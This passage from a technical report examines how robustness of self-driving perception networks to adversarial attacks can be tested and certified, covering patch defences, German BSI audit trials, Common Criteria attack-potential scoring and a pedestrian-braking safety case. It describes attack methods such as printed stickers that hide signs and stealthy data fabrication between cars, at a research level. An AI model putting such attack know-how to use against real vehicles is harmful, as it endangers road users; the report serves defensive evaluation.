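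*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple ways of cleaning images of web pages before an AI agent reads them. Recompressing the image as a JPEG gave 40.0 percent accuracy on 60 pages against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, with an interval of 28.3 to 51.7 percent. Against an attacker who did know, it gave 8.3 percent. The interval correctly describes how much the first result would vary with other pages, but it doesn't account for a different attacker.

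Two further examples show how much measured robustness depends on details of the attack. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) re-examined a defence whose inventors had claimed robustness to adaptive attackers. Simply switching between minimising and maximising when the attack stopped making progress lowered the defence's accuracy from 61.7 to 41.5 percent. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes a defence and also attacks it, which is good practice. The attack has a setting that controls how much weight it gives to avoiding detection. The defended network was 39.6 percent accurate with this set to zero, 27.2 percent at 0.1 and 34.7 percent at 1, where the emphasis on avoiding detection made the attack less damaging. A tester who had tried only the highest setting would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by 7.5 points.

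The re-evaluation closest to cars covers pedestrian detection. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences against printed-style patches on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images. Their measure is average precision, a score up to 100 that falls with missed people and false alarms. Undefended detectors averaged 30.7. For nine of the defences, the paper gives both the mean and the lowest score over the attacks and detectors, which puts the average and the worst case side by side:

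| Defence | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The three leading defences have similar mean scores, but their worst-case scores differ by up to 15 points. Even the lowest score reflects only attacks that were not designed to counter the defence. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks against each defence, they could bypass many of them, though PAD remained relatively robust.

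PAD's result needs some caution. Zheng and colleagues attribute it partly to the complexity of the large model inside PAD, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. The network with useless gradients in the 2020 study had the same advantage until Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random variations of each image. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. In photographs of printed patches, many other defences outperformed PAD because it tends to mistake people for patches and remove them.

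Defences made for driving have the same weakness. Some cars could in future share what they perceive by radio, and an attacker among them could send false object positions. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) shifts a reported object by only half a metre per frame. A published defence that had caught 14 to 73 percent of cruder manipulations caught 5 to 13 percent of these shifts, and two other defences did hardly better than chance.

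*AD²* also includes a detector for attacks on driving cameras, tested only against attackers who don't know about the detector. The paper argues that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which would be hard to produce amid background interference. This may well be right, but it is a claim about the attacker's capabilities, so it belongs among the threat parameters, with a figure that someone can check.

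The advice to design attacks by hand may also become outdated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) benchmarks how well AI agents can break published image defences on their own, a task it describes as hard but within reach for language models. If agents become good at this, testers will be able to produce a far stronger attack in 200 working hours than they can now, and a requirement will have to specify their tools and computing power as well as their time.

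### Where the statistics still hold

The failure-free formula applies to anything that varies by chance, including several parts of an attack test. Once testers have fixed the attack procedure, the test images are a sample, and an interval around robust accuracy is valid for that procedure. The statistical methods in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 are sound under the same condition.

Repeated drives past one printed sticker are also hardly independent if they take place within the same quarter of an hour, because they share the same light. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses a standard 13-second run on real hardware, so 60 runs take 13 minutes of driving. Testers would do better to spread them over several days.

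Statistics can also measure how common attacks are. If inspectors check 3,000 randomly chosen signs and find none manipulated, the share of manipulated signs is below one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence. For someone responsible for overall road deaths, such a low share is a fair reason to spend more on icy roads than on adversarial stickers. But the figure describes the past. If someone published a working print file for such a sticker, the share could rise within a week, and every car with the same network would be vulnerable at once, whereas ordinary failures are spread across the fleet and over years.

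Proofs also avoid the problem, because they cover every option in the stated set, including the attacker's best one. They are possible for detectors as well as for the sign classifiers discussed earlier. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which proves for some objects that no patch within its threat model can hide them. However, defences with proofs perform worse, and their guarantees hold only for the stated set. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, DetectorGuard scored 68.5 with one patch on a YOLO v3 detector, while the best defence without a proof scored 87.4. Both certified defences they tested need assumptions about the patches in advance, such as their number and size.

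A certificate can mislead when an input is changed in ways outside the set it covers. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack" as breaking certified defences. The proof remains valid, but the attack makes changes that are larger than the proof's budget and hard to see, and the defence then issues a certificate for the wrong label.

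### What a failed attack is worth

Without a proof, a tester can honestly report that attackers with specified means, knowledge and time tried and failed. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) gives this kind of detail from the attacker's side. Its attacker sees only the detector's scores, uses patches with a median area of 8.3 percent, and suppresses detection in 77.5 percent of cases. A claim of resistance needs the same details, plus the effort the attackers spent. IT security evaluators have long used scales to score that effort.

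The failure-free formula can be applied to attackers by treating each team as one trial. If five independent teams spend 200 hours each and all fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 45 percent of comparable teams would succeed in that time. With ten teams the limit falls to 26 percent, and reaching 5 percent takes 59 teams and 11,800 hours, about seven years of work for one person. These limits assume that the teams think independently, which is doubtful when they have all read the same papers. They also assume that the real attacker is no better than the teams. Later attackers will be able to use methods published after the test, so the claim needs a date.

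### The requirement that a failed attack yields

With invented figures, a requirement for a stationary car ahead could be:

1. Function and operating conditions: the perception component reports a stationary car in its lane without interruption from 60 to 15 metres before it. It approaches at up to 50 km/h on a straight, dry road in daylight.
2. Attacker's means: the attacker may fix one printed panel of up to 0.25 square metres to the back of the stationary car. He knows the network's weights and every defence in the component, and he can test panels on his own copy as often as he likes.
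3. Measure: the number of approaches with an interruption, counted separately for each team's best panel. Nobody averages over teams.
4. Threshold: no interruption in 60 approaches with any panel, or with no panel.
5. Test procedure and effort: five teams from outside the supplier's company work for 200 hours each, without contact, on computers of an agreed size. Each designs an attack for this particular defence, increases the number of steps until the result stops changing, and tries at least one method that needs no gradients. The drives take 360 approaches, or 12 hours at two minutes each, spread over at least three days. The report says "five teams failed to hide the car within 200 hours each", with the date, and gives no failure rate per kilometre.
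6. Exact system version tested: the camera, the network's weights, the defence with all its settings, the cut-off score and the tracker, each with its version number.

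## Audits by IT security evaluators: the German trials and Common Criteria

If five teams each fail to hide a car within 200 hours, the customer still has to decide whether a real attacker would spend more. Laboratories that test the chips in bank cards and passports address this question in every evaluation with a points table that scores the attacker's time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certifies products after such evaluations, and since 2022 it has also been looking for a way to audit neural networks in cars.

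### Fifty requirements graded by risk

BSI first commissioned a preparatory project, AIMobilityAuditPrep, from the car-parts supplier ZF, with the testing company TÜViT as another partner. Hammerschmidt, in *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, reports that the partners wanted to produce a modular technical guideline that could feed into UN vehicle regulations. Silke Bargstädt-Franke of BSI told him that testing standards for AI systems in cars "cannot be developed on paper". The project therefore combined a list of requirements with a trial audit. BSI's summary of the final results, *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), limits the scope to certain aspects of AI in cars.

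*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, lists 50 requirements on performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation. They took what matters for AI from existing safety and security standards, reworded it where necessary and added requirements of their own. Some requirements apply to the whole system and others only to its AI part. The paper leaves fairness and privacy to later work.

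Each requirement has a grade for each of the four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) in ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics. The standard assigns each hazard a level from A, the lowest risk, to D, based on how often the dangerous situation arises, how well people can control it and how badly it could injure them. An auditor who knows a function's level can pick out the requirements marked "highly recommended" for it.

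Grading by ASIL makes less difference than it appears to, because the three requirements that the group tried out are highly recommended at all four levels. The wording would be the same for a road-sign display and an emergency brake. The ASIL also doesn't account for attackers. It is based partly on how often a situation arises in ordinary traffic, but someone with a sticker can make a rare situation happen every few minutes at a busy junction.

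According to von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*, the requirement on worst-case performance draws on ISO 26262 methods such as fault injection, stress tests, tests based on field experience and "error guessing", in which an engineer tries inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. These methods find random faults and weaknesses that someone can imagine, but no engineer would guess the sticker pattern that an optimisation program finds after ten thousand steps.

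### A sign classifier on trial

Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten candidate functions for the trial, from collision avoidance to driver monitoring. They rated each on safety relevance, audit difficulty, ease of attack, resources needed and how far the results would apply to other functions. They shortlisted lane keeping, road user detection and a traffic sign assistant. The team chose the sign assistant, which only shows the driver the current signs, because it was the simplest to audit, although it mattered least for safety. BSI (2022) published preparations for tests on two functions.

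The group trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection with 43 kinds of sign. The network receives a crop that a separate detector would cut out of the camera image, and it classifies more than 99 percent of clean crops correctly. For each requirement, the auditors chose and justified any parameters, described the procedure and gave a verdict:

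| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: performance within the allowed worst-case error | More than 90% accuracy in simulated heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 crops correct (78.7%) | Fail |
| 7, alternative version | More than 90% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 | 552 of 2,580 crops correct (21.4%) | Fail |
| 30: independent training, test and evaluation data | Inspection of code and documentation | Three separate datasets | Pass |
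| 33: explained decisions | Maps of the image regions that most influenced the output, for 60 crops per class | The network looks at the centre of the image | Pass |

The last pass provides almost no assurance against an attacker. The maps came from ordinary crops, in which the sign fills the centre, so almost any working classifier would pass. An attacker's sticker would also be on the sign, the region this network relies on.

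Requirement 30 is more useful, because the network can't be judged fairly on images it has already seen. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against putting pictures from one video of a scene in different datasets. An auditor who checks only for duplicate files would miss this overlap, since consecutive frames are different files with nearly the same content.

### Where the 90 percent came from

Alagarswamy and colleagues set the accuracy threshold in heavy rain at 90 percent because such rain is common in Germany and, in their view, the assistant is still reliable enough at that accuracy. They add that the figure is only an example, and that in practice domain experts would have to justify it and decide how strong the simulated rain should be. An example figure is fair for demonstrating a procedure, but the verdict depends on the threshold, and the trial does not show how an expert would arrive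 at it.

One way to set the required accuracy would be to start from the consequences of an error. At 90 percent accuracy, a driver who passes 20 signs an hour in the rain would see two of them displayed wrongly, which is annoying. If the car set its own speed from the same output, an error could make it accelerate from 60 to 120 km/h. Alagarswamy and colleagues expect that the function might then be rated ASIL A, and note that the required accuracy may have to change with the level of automation.

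Accuracy over all signs is also a poor measure here, because an attacker who wants cars to drive through junctions needs the network to misread only one class. The 2,580 crops correspond to 60 for each of the 43 classes. A network that misread every stop sign and got everything else right would score 97.7 percent, and one that misread four whole classes would still pass with 90.7 percent.

The heavy rain simulation scatters drops at random and averages the result over 2,580 random patterns, so it doesn't measure a worst case either. PGD searches for bad cases, so the two versions of requirement 7 measure different things against the same 90 percent threshold.

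With 2,580 crops, sampling error is less than two percentage points, too small to explain the failures. The published description gives the PGD budget as 0.3 but omits the norm and the number of steps, so a second laboratory could not tell which attack to repeat. If 0.3 is an L-infinity budget on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could shift every value by 76 brightness steps out of 255, nearly ten times the common limit. If it is an L2 budget for a crop of 64 by 64 pixels, the total change allowed is 111 times smaller. An undefended network usually scores close to zero under an L-infinity attack of this size, so a score of 21 percent suggests either the smaller L2 budget or a weak attack.

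Alagarswamy and colleagues write that physical attacks pose a larger threat than digital ones and are more important to test against, but they did not test any. Their next steps include real hardware, test facilities, more complex systems and products from industry.

### From the trial to the UN working party

According to B2B Cyber Security, the follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to develop concrete test criteria and recommendations. In June 2023 von Twickel reported that it was under way. It aimed to examine more complex systems and industrial-quality products, test how good current defences are, and write a technical guideline for vehicle approval.

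BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) reached the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles through two linked BSI submissions, GRVA-21-27 and GRVA-21-28, both dated 20 January 2025. GlobalAutoRegs lists them under the agenda item on AI in vehicles. The title covers both steps that the 2022 trial had combined, deriving a requirement and evaluating it in practice. Process guidelines normally leave the figures to whoever applies them. That would suit BSI's wish for a modular method, but two manufacturers could then follow the guidelines properly and end up with different sticker sizes and pass marks.

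The UN has not turned this into a rule. In March 2025, the United Kingdom and Germany proposed an informal working group on AI, and the UN forum set it up the same month. Approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to the text accompanying the proposal on GlobalAutoRegs. By January 2026 the group was working on terms, definitions and a collection of use cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*. Canada's representative praised the work but advised the experts not to regard the field as ready for regulation.

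BSI has meanwhile drafted general criteria for auditing AI, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5). According to usd's *A5* (2026), the office published the draft in the summer of 2026 and took comments until 31 August. usd, a security consultancy, describes the first criteria as a baseline that does not depend on the technology or the application. The audit method follows BSI's catalogue for cloud services and an international auditing standard, ISAE 3000. Such a baseline can require a supplier to test against manipulated inputs and keep records, but it can't specify the area of a sticker or the distance to a sign, so cars would need a separate module.

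On its page *Automated driving as an AI application area*, BSI says it wants AI systems in cars to demonstrate "maximum resilience" against attacks. It mentions signs projected on to walls and signs on electronic billboards, which a car can recognise as false only from the context. Maximum resilience cannot be tested, so such a module would have to add requirements that a laboratory can check, such as whether a car ignores a projected sign of known brightness and size.

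### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

In the trial, a supplier, a testing company and an authority worked on the same team. That is sensible for research, but a certificate requires them to have separate roles. Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and its division of work goes roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a *security target*. It identifies the product and its version, describes the threats it has to withstand, and lists the security functions and the depth of testing.
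2. A licensed laboratory that is independent of the developer checks the documents and the design, repeats some of the developer's tests and then attacks the product.
3. A certification body, which in Germany is BSI, supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate.

Customers or authorities can also write a *protection profile*, a template for the security targets of a whole class of products. A protection profile for sign recognition could specify the attacker's paper and printer for every manufacturer, which answers the earlier question of who should set them. Each supplier would then add only the details of its own product.

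The attack phase is called vulnerability analysis and has five levels. At level 1, the evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and try to exploit them. At level 2 they also examine the product's manuals and design, and at level 3 its source code. Levels 4 and 5 require a more methodical search. The attacker that the product has to withstand is rated "basic" at levels 1 and 2, "enhanced-basic" at level 3, "moderate" at level 4 and "high" at level 5.

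Those words have a definition in points. The evaluators' handbook, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, has five factors in its 2017 edition:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
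| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several kinds of custom-made 9 |

The evaluators add up the points for the cheapest attack that works. The sum is the attack potential, and it decides which levels the product passes:

| Points for the cheapest successful attack | Attacker who could do it | Levels passed |
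|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | 1 to 5 |

A product can pass even if the laboratory has broken it. If the only successful attack is rated at 21 points and the security target claims level 3, the evaluators record a residual vulnerability and the product is still certified. This is more honest than a plain claim of robustness, because the certificate means that attacks rated below a stated number of points failed.

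Car makers already know these five factors from ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, which offers them in an annex for judging how feasible an attack is.

### What a printed sticker scores

Take a sticker that makes a production car overlook a stop sign. Whoever scores it has to imagine how an attacker would get there, and two reasonable evaluators could imagine very different routes:

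| Factor | Developed from scratch | Made with ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the product | A rented car for three weeks: 4 | A rented car for an afternoon: 1 |
| Equipment | Own attack software, powerful workstation: 4 | Office printer, downloaded software: 0 |
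| Total | 21 | 5 |

The car passes level 4 if the attack is rated at 21 points but fails even level 1 if it is rated at 5, though the sticker on the sign may be the same in both cases.

Evidence on the real effort supports the higher score, at least for when it was gathered. In 2023, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who know both AI and cybersecurity, examined what such an attack would require of a competent outsider. They chose GRAPHITE, a published attack that computes sticker patterns for signs, and wrote their own version because the GRAPHITE paper left out several settings and the published code needed repairs.

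Their copy of GRAPHITE came close to the published result, fooling a sign classifier in 75.4 percent of 100 simulated variations of the image, compared with 77.5 percent for the original. The rate fell to 55.0 percent on variations that differed from those used to optimise the patterns. In another simulation, a change of perspective alone reduced the rate from 70 to 23 percent, and a combination of five changes reduced it to between 7 and 18 percent. They then stuck printed patterns on a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in the light made little difference, but small changes in the camera's angle or distance could determine whether the attack worked.

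Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that they could not set up a stable way of making robust stickers in the limited time they had, and that no standard software existed for it. They don't report how many weeks they spent, so an evaluator can't use their report to score the first factor, elapsed time. They also tested only one attack, GRAPHITE. Six years earlier, the black and white stickers of Eykholt's group had worked against one classifier in all fifteen camera positions, so the difficulty is partly specific to GRAPHITE.

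Earlier work on a real car supports this. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes an attack on a car whose network the researchers did not know. They used a television to narrow the candidates to a few dozen signs, chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them on a test range in the Negev desert. An attacker could use a quiet road instead of the test range, but would still need weeks of preparation.

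Earlier requirements in this report assume that the attacker knows the weights, because this makes the test stricter. In the points table, the same assumption makes the attack count as harder. If an attacker needs the weights and the supplier guards them well, the evaluator adds 7 points for sensitive knowledge. Making the sticker from scratch then scores 28 points, and the car passes level 5. So the testers should use the weights to find stickers quickly, then check whether an attacker without them could have made an equally good sticker by practising on an open-source network. The evaluator should add the 7 points only if such an attacker could not.

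The table has no row for how often an attack works. Unlike a forged key, which either opens a lock or doesn't, a sticker may hide a sign on one approach in five. The security target should state in advance whether this counts as a successful attack. Otherwise, the evaluator has to decide.

The easiest attack is to put a bag over the sign, which scores close to zero. Hamon and Junklewitz similarly note that random changes to a sign might have much the same effect as an elaborate pattern. If the evaluators counted such attacks, every car would fail, so the security target has to exclude signs that a human driver could no longer read.

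A single sum also combines the effort of finding an attack with the effort of repeating it. Smart card evaluators use their own table, which scores the two separately. That would suit stickers well, because an expert may need two months to find a layout, but anyone with the print file can then repeat the attack in five minutes, on any number of signs.

### Error rates for forged fingerprints

Biometric readers, which recognise fingerprints or faces, are the closest precedent. They too use pattern recognition, and their attackers put a forged object in front of a sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3 lays down how testers measure and report a reader's resistance to such forgeries. They group the forgeries into species, each made by one production method, such as silicone fingerprints or printed photographs of a face. For each species they compute

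$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{forgeries that the reader takes for genuine}}{\text{forgeries presented}}$$

and they also report how often the reader rejects genuine fingers or faces. The standard sets no pass mark.

Reporting results separately for each species prevents the averaging problem seen with sticker layouts, because good results against paper photographs can't offset poor ones against silicone masks.

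The idea of a species is even more useful for adversarial stickers, because it separates the recipe from the sticker layout it produces. A layout optimised against release 4.2 of a network may have no effect on release 4.3, so a collection of print files soon goes out of date. With a recipe, such as "two rectangles of plain paper, optimised with this program over these distances", testers can repeat the optimisation on the weights of any new release and compare the error rates.

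A recipe's error rate is useful for comparing releases, but the verdict has to be based on the recipe's most harmful sticker, since an attacker would use that one.

BSI cautions that the conditions for biometrics and for automated driving "differ considerably". A fingerprint reader stays in one place and a genuine user it rejects can try again, whereas a car passes a sign once, in whatever light there is, and has to react in time.

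Biometric evaluations do combine error rates with attack potential. ISO/IEC 19989 (2020) adapts Common Criteria evaluations to biometric systems, including their detection of forgeries. A protection profile for road signs could also combine the two, using attack-potential points to decide which recipes the testers must include and error rates to decide whether a recipe succeeded.

### A lighter scheme

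A full Common Criteria evaluation is slow and expensive, and the product keeps changing. Wallace Ruiz, of the testing company DEKRA, argues in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem* (2026) that a full evaluation may be difficult for AI systems that keep learning, and proposes SESIP instead. SESIP is a lighter scheme for connected devices that builds on Common Criteria and has five levels. It could focus on one well-defined component in one configuration, including the network's weights, pre- and post-processing, interfaces and update mechanism.

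His slides include a draft requirement that an adversarial pattern within a *perturbation boundary* must not cause a prediction error above an *error boundary*. This is a good start, because the supplier would have to state the pattern and both boundaries in the security target. But "prediction error" suits a classifier better than a detector that misses a sign, and the requirement doesn't include distance, light or speed.

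The tests would become harder with each level:

| SESIP level | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| 2 | Random changes to the input, or publicly available tools |
| 3 | Current attacks designed for the specific field |
| 4 and 5 | Formal or semi-formal arguments for robustness |

The two options at level 2 differ greatly in strictness. In the toy network described earlier, the worst change shifted the score 111 times as much as random noise of the same size, so a supplier given the choice will pick random noise. Level 3 is close to the requirements for testers in earlier sections. Levels 4 and 5 might be unachievable for the large detectors in cars, since proofs exist mainly for small stickers and for classifiers.

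SESIP also lets a supplier reuse an existing certificate for an encryption library or a secure start-up procedure without testing that part again. This works well for such parts because an encryption library does the same thing in every product. Robustness to stickers doesn't carry over in the same way, because a new lens, exposure setting or cut-off score can make a harmless sticker dangerous. A certificate for the network alone would therefore be weak evidence that the car is robust.

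According to Wallace Ruiz, SESIP lacks security requirements written for AI, rules for retraining and adversarial testing, and a catalogue of attack methods. The catalogue matters most for the scores. In the smart card industry, laboratories, certification bodies and manufacturers meet regularly to agree on how much effort a known attack takes, which keeps two evaluators from giving the same attack 21 and 5 points, but nobody does this for attacks on vehicle perception.

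### When a certified component fails

The separation of roles and the limit on effort both carry over easily to cars. Under the automotive standards described in the background section, developers mostly make the case for their own systems. An outside laboratory that has to defend its scores before an authority has less reason to stop looking for weaknesses early. But laboratories depend on suppliers for business, so the certification body needs to read the attack reports as well as the verdicts.

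The usual way of fixing a security flaw works poorly for neural networks. When evaluators break an ordinary program, they can generally find the cause, such as a missing check on the length of an input. The developer adds the check, the laboratory repeats the attack, and everyone can see why it no longer works. A network has no such line of code to correct. The supplier can add the successful sticker to the training data, and the retrained network will probably recognise signs that carry it. But retraining changes millions of weights, the next-best sticker may work just as well, and some other sign may now be easier to attack. When a supplier calls a network "patched", it therefore means only that one known attack has stopped working.

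After a failure, the laboratory therefore has to repeat the whole search, not just the attack that succeeded. This makes failure expensive, and suppliers will want a smaller retest. A compromise would be to allow a shorter search after retraining, provided that it starts from every attack recipe that worked before. The question of how much to repeat also comes up after any ordinary software update.

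An attack's score can also fall over time, even if the car doesn't change. Suppose a laboratory gives 21 points to a sticker attack developed from scratch, and the car passes level 4. A year later, someone publishes working code and print files online. The attack then takes a week, the software counts as standard equipment, and a proficient person can do what once required an expert. The attack would now score 5 points, and the same car would fail at every level.

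Such tools were still scarce in December 2024, when *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found few realistic attacks on sign classifiers that assume full knowledge of the network. This could change quickly if AI agents learn to carry out such attacks by themselves, as the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* anticipates for digital images.

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes a scale that could help decide when a score needs revision. Its four levels of concreteness run from theoretical research not tied to any vehicle to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. A certification body could track known attacks and order a new score whenever one moves up a level. Certificates for ordinary software also become outdated as attacks get easier, but the supplier can usually ship a targeted correction. For a perception network,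 the supplier would have to retrain the network and repeat the search, and cars using it would stay exposed in the meantime.

In such a scheme, the risk grade from the German trial could set the strength of the test, which it did not do for any of the three requirements tried in 2022. The grade, an ASIL, describes how much harm a failure does, and attack potential describes how much effort it takes to cause one. A rule could require resistance to stronger attackers at higher ASILs, so that a sign display has to withstand basic attackers and an emergency brake has to withstand moderate ones.

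### The requirement that a security evaluation yields

With invented figures, a requirement for a speed limit function could be:

1. Function and operating conditions: the perception component reports the correct limit by the time the car is 15 metres before the sign. The car approaches at up to 50 km/h in daylight, on a dry road or under sprinklers that deliver 10 millimetres of water an hour.
2. Attacker's means: the attacker puts printed stickers of at most 624 square centimetres on the face of one sign, and drivers can still read it. The component has to withstand every such attack that costs fewer than 14 points in the 2017 table. Points for knowing the weights count only if no equally good sticker comes from an open-source network.
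3. Measure: the number of approaches with a wrong or missing limit, counted separately for each sticker in each condition. The report groups the stickers by recipe and gives the rate for the unaltered sign.
4. Threshold: a sticker is a successful attack if the component fails in at least 6 of 60 approaches, and the component passes if no successful attack costs fewer than 14 points. A sticker that truly works on one approach in five would escape notice about 1 percent of the time. With the unaltered sign, no failure in 60 approaches is allowed.
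5. Test procedure and effort: two licensed laboratories work separately for 400 hours each. They apply every recipe in the current catalogue to the exact network under test and add at least one of their own. Each drives its five worst stickers, which makes 1,320 approaches with the unaltered sign, or 44 hours at two minutes each. They give written reasons for every score, and the certification body settles any difference of more than four points. After a failure, the supplier retrains and both laboratories repeat the whole search.
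6. Exact system version tested: the camera, the image processing, the network's weights, the cut-off score and the tracker, each with its version number. The certificate carries the date of the scores. The laboratories score all known attacks again every year, and within a month if someone publishes a working tool.

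## Pedestrian emergency braking: dividing robustness between network and vehicle

An attack score measures how hard it is to fool a perception component. Whether the car then hits someone also depends on its speed, brakes and other sensors. Protection can come from any of these, so someone has to decide how much the network must provide. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a good example because the full safety case for one such system is public.

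### From one sentence to six numbers

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE and several companies developed it and warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its operating conditions are deliberately easy: rural roads in clear daylight, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

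SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision. If that is less than four seconds, a YOLO network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the developers call a safety cage, compares the image with the training data and rejects unfamiliar objects. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes all these checks.

| Level | Requirement |
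|---|---|
| Vehicle | Start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Pedestrian recognition | Identify the pedestrian in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is under 4 seconds; reject false positives that don't resemble the training data |
| Detector, in numbers | At least 93% accuracy within 80 m; at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m; at most 0.1% false positives per image; in 99% of sequences of five images, at most one miss; position correct to 50 cm; at least 10 images a second |

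The wording in this table can be traced from top to bottom, but the numbers come from elsewhere. The developers took the 93 percent from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, and then checked that SMIRK could reach it. The four seconds come from an earlier braking system, and the developers confirmed them by calculating braking distances. The 80 metres are consistent with the four seconds, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time. Nobody derived the 93 percent from a tolerable number of collisions. A practitioner interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues said that engineers have to work through such a hierarchy in both directions, and SMIRK is an example of this.

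Deliberate attacks were out of scope. SMIRK's developers followed ISO 21448, which excludes them, and gave security a low priority.

### How SMIRK passed

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians were a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, none of whom appeared in the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
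|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector needs the safety cage to meet the limit on false positives, but the cage adds misses. With the cage, SMIRK passes the test for sequences only because the test allowed 3 percent, and it would have failed the requirement as written.

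The developers also ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, a covering array for 2,430 combinations. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit him at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. Both scenarios counted as passes, because the vehicle requirement is to *start* braking. Perhaps no car could have avoided that collision. But testing against a requirement that ends at the brake signal doesn't establish how much perception delay the car can tolerate, and an attacker exploits that delay.

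### How many frames the car can lose

A car at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ to stop. If it can first detect the pedestrian at distance $D$, the time left before braking must start is

$$t = \frac{D - v^2/2a}{v}$$

A car braking at 7 m/s² from 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) stops in about 20 metres. If a pedestrian is first detectable at 80 metres, the car can travel 60 metres before it must brake. That takes 3.6 seconds, or 36 frames at ten frames a second. This ignores the time the software and the brakes need to respond.

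SMIRK doesn't get all 36, because its detector runs only once the time to collision drops below four seconds. For a pedestrian who stands still, the formula then becomes $t = 4 - v/2a$:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Frames from 80 m | Frames from 4 seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 90 | 34 |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 47 | 30 |
| 60 km/h | 20 m | 36 | 28 |
| 70 km/h | 27 m | 27 | 26 |

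Suppose the detector misses 7 percent of frames, each independently. The probability of missing five given frames in a row is then 0.07⁵, about two in a million. A run of five misses would occur somewhere within the 36 frames in about one approach in 20,000, and would still leave 31 other frames for detection. The probability of missing all 36 is about 10⁻⁴². On this calculation, a detector with a 7 percent miss rate is far better than the car needs.

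### Misses that come together

The multiplication is valid only if a miss in one frame makes the next miss no more likely. In general, the probability of $k$ misses in a row is

$$P(M_1 \dots M_k) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1) \cdots P(M_k \mid M_1 \dots M_{k-1})$$

where $M_i$ is a miss in frame $i$. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes under the same light, so the later factors are usually much larger than the first. If a printed shirt raises them from 7 to 95 percent, five misses in a row have a probability of 5.7 percent, about 34,000 times the independent figure.

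SMIRK's misses clustered within image sequences even without an attacker. With the safety cage, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in just under 2 percent of images within 80 metres. If misses were independent, 0.37 percent of the five-image sequences would contain two or more, but Borg and colleagues measured 2.3 percent, about six times as many. One pedestrian, the male road worker, accounts for most of this. Over all distances, he appeared in 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the safety cage added.

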